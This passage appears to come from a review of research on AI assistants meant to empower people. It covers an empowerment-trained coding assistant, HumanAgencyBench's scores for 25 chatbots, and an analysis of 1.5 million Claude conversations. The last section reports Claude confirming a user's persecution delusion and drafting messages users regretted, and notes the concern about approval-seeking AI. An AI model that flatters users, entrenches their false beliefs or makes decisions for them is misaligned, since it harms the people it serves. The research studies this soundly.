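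The experiment shows that a robot can learn a sequence of helpful steps from this objective. It gives little evidence that the objective is better than the alternatives, because the main paper compares the robot with no other assistant, and a robot that maximized empowerment or counted choices would probably open the door too. The grid contained only one person, so the experiment did not test the rules for weighing people against each other. The robot also practised with a person who behaved as its model predicted, so the experiment could not show what happens when that model is wrong.

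### Coding assistants that write only the predictable part

Programmers who use AI often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part that was wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has to make a decision.

Their method, called Empower, begins with a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model reads the code before the cut and estimates how likely the real continuation was, one token at a time. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The training example is the longest continuation that satisfies

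$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation}\mid\text{code so far})<\eta$$

Here π̂ is the probability that the language model assigns to the whole continuation, and η is a threshold that the designer chooses. The condition holds when π̂ is greater than 2<sup>−η</sup>. The simulated tests used an η of 0.32, which makes the limit about 0.80. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The probability of the first four together is 0.83, but adding the fifth lowers it to 0.33. The example therefore ends after the fourth token, and the assistant learns to write those four tokens and then stop.

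The scoring language model is not given the programming problem, so code counts as predictable only if it is likely given the earlier code alone. Nobody has to rate suggestions or tell the assistant what the program is for.

Predictability is only indirectly linked to empowerment. A programmer's next token can't carry more information about the rest of the program than its own unpredictability allows, so a predictable token has little effective empowerment, and the programmer loses little if the assistant writes it. But an unpredictable token isn't necessarily important. A variable's name is hard to guess and reappears throughout the later code, so it can carry a lot of information without affecting what the program does.

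Ellis and colleagues also estimate unpredictability from the one continuation a person wrote, not from all the continuations they might have written. Suppose nine programmers in ten would sort a list in ascending order and one would sort it in descending order. Ascending order has a probability of 0.9, which can pass the threshold, so the assistant may learn to write it. A programmer who wants descending order then has to notice and reject the suggestion.

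### Simulated programmers

In the first set of tests, the language model Gemma 3 27B simulated the human programmer. It had also written the "human" solutions to 4,138 problems that the assistants were trained on. In each of up to fifty rounds per program, the assistant suggested some code, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and added up to ten tokens. The table gives the share of 554 competitive programming problems that were solved correctly.

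| Assistant | Empower | Trained to write 20 tokens | Untrained | Untrained, at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 6.2% |

Empower raised the success rate by 93% to 151% compared with training on twenty-token continuations. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 192%, but in its tables only the Llama assistant paired with the larger Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer comes close to that. With the same programmer, the two Qwen assistants gained 31% and 72%. Empower's lead over the best alternative was sometimes small. The smaller Qwen assistant reached 21.8% with Empower and 19.8% when untrained and limited to ten tokens, a gap about the size of the standard error.

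The tables don't include results for a simulated programmer working alone, so they compare the assistants with each other but don't show that any of them was better than no help. Without any accepted suggestions, the programmer could write at most 500 tokens, so longer solutions depended on the assistant.

### Eighteen real programmers

Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with eighteen people. Each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the Llama assistant trained with Empower, and the other was an untrained version that could suggest at most twenty tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

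| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the eighteen said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a split that could easily be due to chance. The paper doesn't report whether people finished more of the problem, or worked faster, with either assistant.

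The researchers set η to 4 because people in a pilot study had preferred that value. This is much looser than the 0.32 used in the simulations, since a continuation needs a probability of only one in sixteen. If every token had a probability of 0.95, the stricter setting would allow four tokens and the looser one 54. The assistant tested with real programmers could therefore suggest longer and less certain text than the one in the simulations.

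### Whether saving keystrokes is a capability

The Empower assistant may not have saved the most typing. Based on averages, it showed each person about 9,000 characters, and the untrained assistant showed about 27,000. People accepted about 17 of Empower's suggestions and about 21 of the untrained assistant's. If accepted suggestions were of average length, each person kept about 570 characters from Empower and 1,430 from the untrained assistant. Accepted suggestions may have been shorter than average, which would change these figures, but people probably preferred an assistant that gave them less to read over one that typed more for them.

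In Sen's terms, saved effort is a resource, like a bicycle, and conversion factors determine what it adds to a person's capability set. A fast typist who could have written the same program anyway gains a few minutes. If those minutes let her both finish her work and collect her children from school, she gains a combination of functionings she didn't have before. Someone with an injured hand might gain the opportunity to write programs at all. A beginner who accepts code she can't read gets a program but may be unable to repair it. For many programmers, the benefit would be weak in London and Heidari's sense.

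The success rate in the simulated tests is closer to a capability. The assistant didn't see the problems, so it had to help the programmer reach 554 different goals without knowing which one she had. The share solved is roughly her average chance of reaching a goal if she pursues it. Ellis and colleagues also reported a version that takes effort into account, in which a correct solution scores

$$0.999^{\,0.1\times\text{tokens read}\,+\,0.5\times\text{tokens written}}$$

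and a wrong one scores 0. A correct program that took 400 tokens of reading and 200 of writing scores about 0.87. This has the same form as goal-attainment capability, C, with effort in place of delay. With Gemma as the programmer, the Empower assistants averaged about 0.15 and no alternative did better than 0.09. So the best evidence that the method widens what a programmer can achieve comes from a programmer who isn't a person.

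Outside programming, the stopping rule could fail badly, because predictable text can also be important. The words "I'm sorry" are easy to predict at the start of an apology, but it matters who decides to write them.

### How chatbots respond to simulated users

Most people use assistants that nobody trained to maximize empowerment. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 such models on six behaviours they think support human agency, a person's capacity to deliberately shape her future through her actions. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour. Another model, o3, marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. For example, a reply lost seven points if the user had asked for guidance without the final answer and the reply gave it anyway.

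| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Ranks an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, above conventional benefits such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a detailed paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
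| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Scores behind the averages varied widely. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, while xAI's averaged 17.8%. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but did worst at respecting unusual values. Newer models did not always do better. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

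The scores depend on disputed judgements about what supports agency. The benchmark treats a clarifying question as the better reply in all 500 cases, though Sturgeon and colleagues concede that an experienced user may know her request is ambiguous and still want an immediate answer. Heitzig and Potham's robot would ask only when the expected gain outweighed the delay. When 468 people rated a sample of replies, o3's ratings matched their average better than individual people's ratings matched one another. That supports using o3 to score replies, but it also shows how little people agree about agency.

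The benchmark covers single messages in English, and the newest models it tests, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025. It scores what a model writes, and the replies don't affect any real person.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that real people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude over about a week in December 2025. The researchers used language models to classify the transcripts and protect users' privacy. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

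They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, and for users who handed over their moral judgements or value-laden actions to Claude. They mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values. The most common severe form was the potential for false beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion of persecution, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe forms each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

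Moderate cases were more common, and rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Ellis and colleagues therefore tested their assistants in one of the areas where this problem is rarest, coding.

Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot.

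Classification errors could also push the rates up. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The researchers found that over 95% of the ratings they checked fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so this doesn't rule out such errors. They warn against treating the rates as precise and expect the rates for other companies' chatbots to differ.

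They also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from new models, different users or a change in who gave feedback. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with this potential, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. They did so less often than average when they had acted against their own values.

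This fits Mitelut and colleagues' worry about AI that optimizes for approval, though the evidence on training is mixed. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. They then used a standard preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will like, to choose among up to 32 answers. Choosing this way barely changed the share of disempowering replies.

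Their concept of disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". In one of their examples, somebody who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to draft a public comment, and the draft misstates her view. This counts as disempowerment even though she could still write the comment herself. Losing the skill of navigating by the stars doesn't count if a person has GPS and the loss doesn't stop her from acting on her values. In Sen's vocabulary, the study is mostly about functionings. Its transcripts, like other interaction logs, may not show the loss of an option that nobody tries to use.

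### Lasting changes in what people can do

None of these studies tested what people could do after the assistant had gone.

| Study | Whom it studied | Contact with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, blocks | Simulated person in a grid | One trial at a time |
| Du and colleagues, lander | 20 people | 50 games with each copilot |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Simulated agents | Simulated episodes |
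| Myers and colleagues | Simulated people in grids and game worlds | Simulated episodes |
| Heitzig and Potham | Simulated person in a grid | Five training runs |
| Ellis and colleagues, benchmark | Simulated programmers | Up to 50 rounds per problem |
| Ellis and colleagues, user study | 18 people | 15 minutes with each assistant |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Simulated users | One message |
| Sharma and colleagues | Real Claude users | One conversation at a time |

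Two of the experiments came close to testing whether people could do more on their own after using an assistant. Du and colleagues' players practised without a copilot before the experiment, and Ellis and colleagues' programmers worked alone for 25 minutes, but neither group took an unaided test afterwards. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomized trials of sustained AI use that found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological and social health, but those trials did not measure what people had become able to do.

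A direct test would be to give some programmers an assistant for several months and others none, then have both groups solve new problems with and without it. An assistant that writes routine code might leave people more practised at making decisions, or less able to write the routine parts themselves. Comparing results with and without the assistant would show how much of any gain remains when it is taken away.
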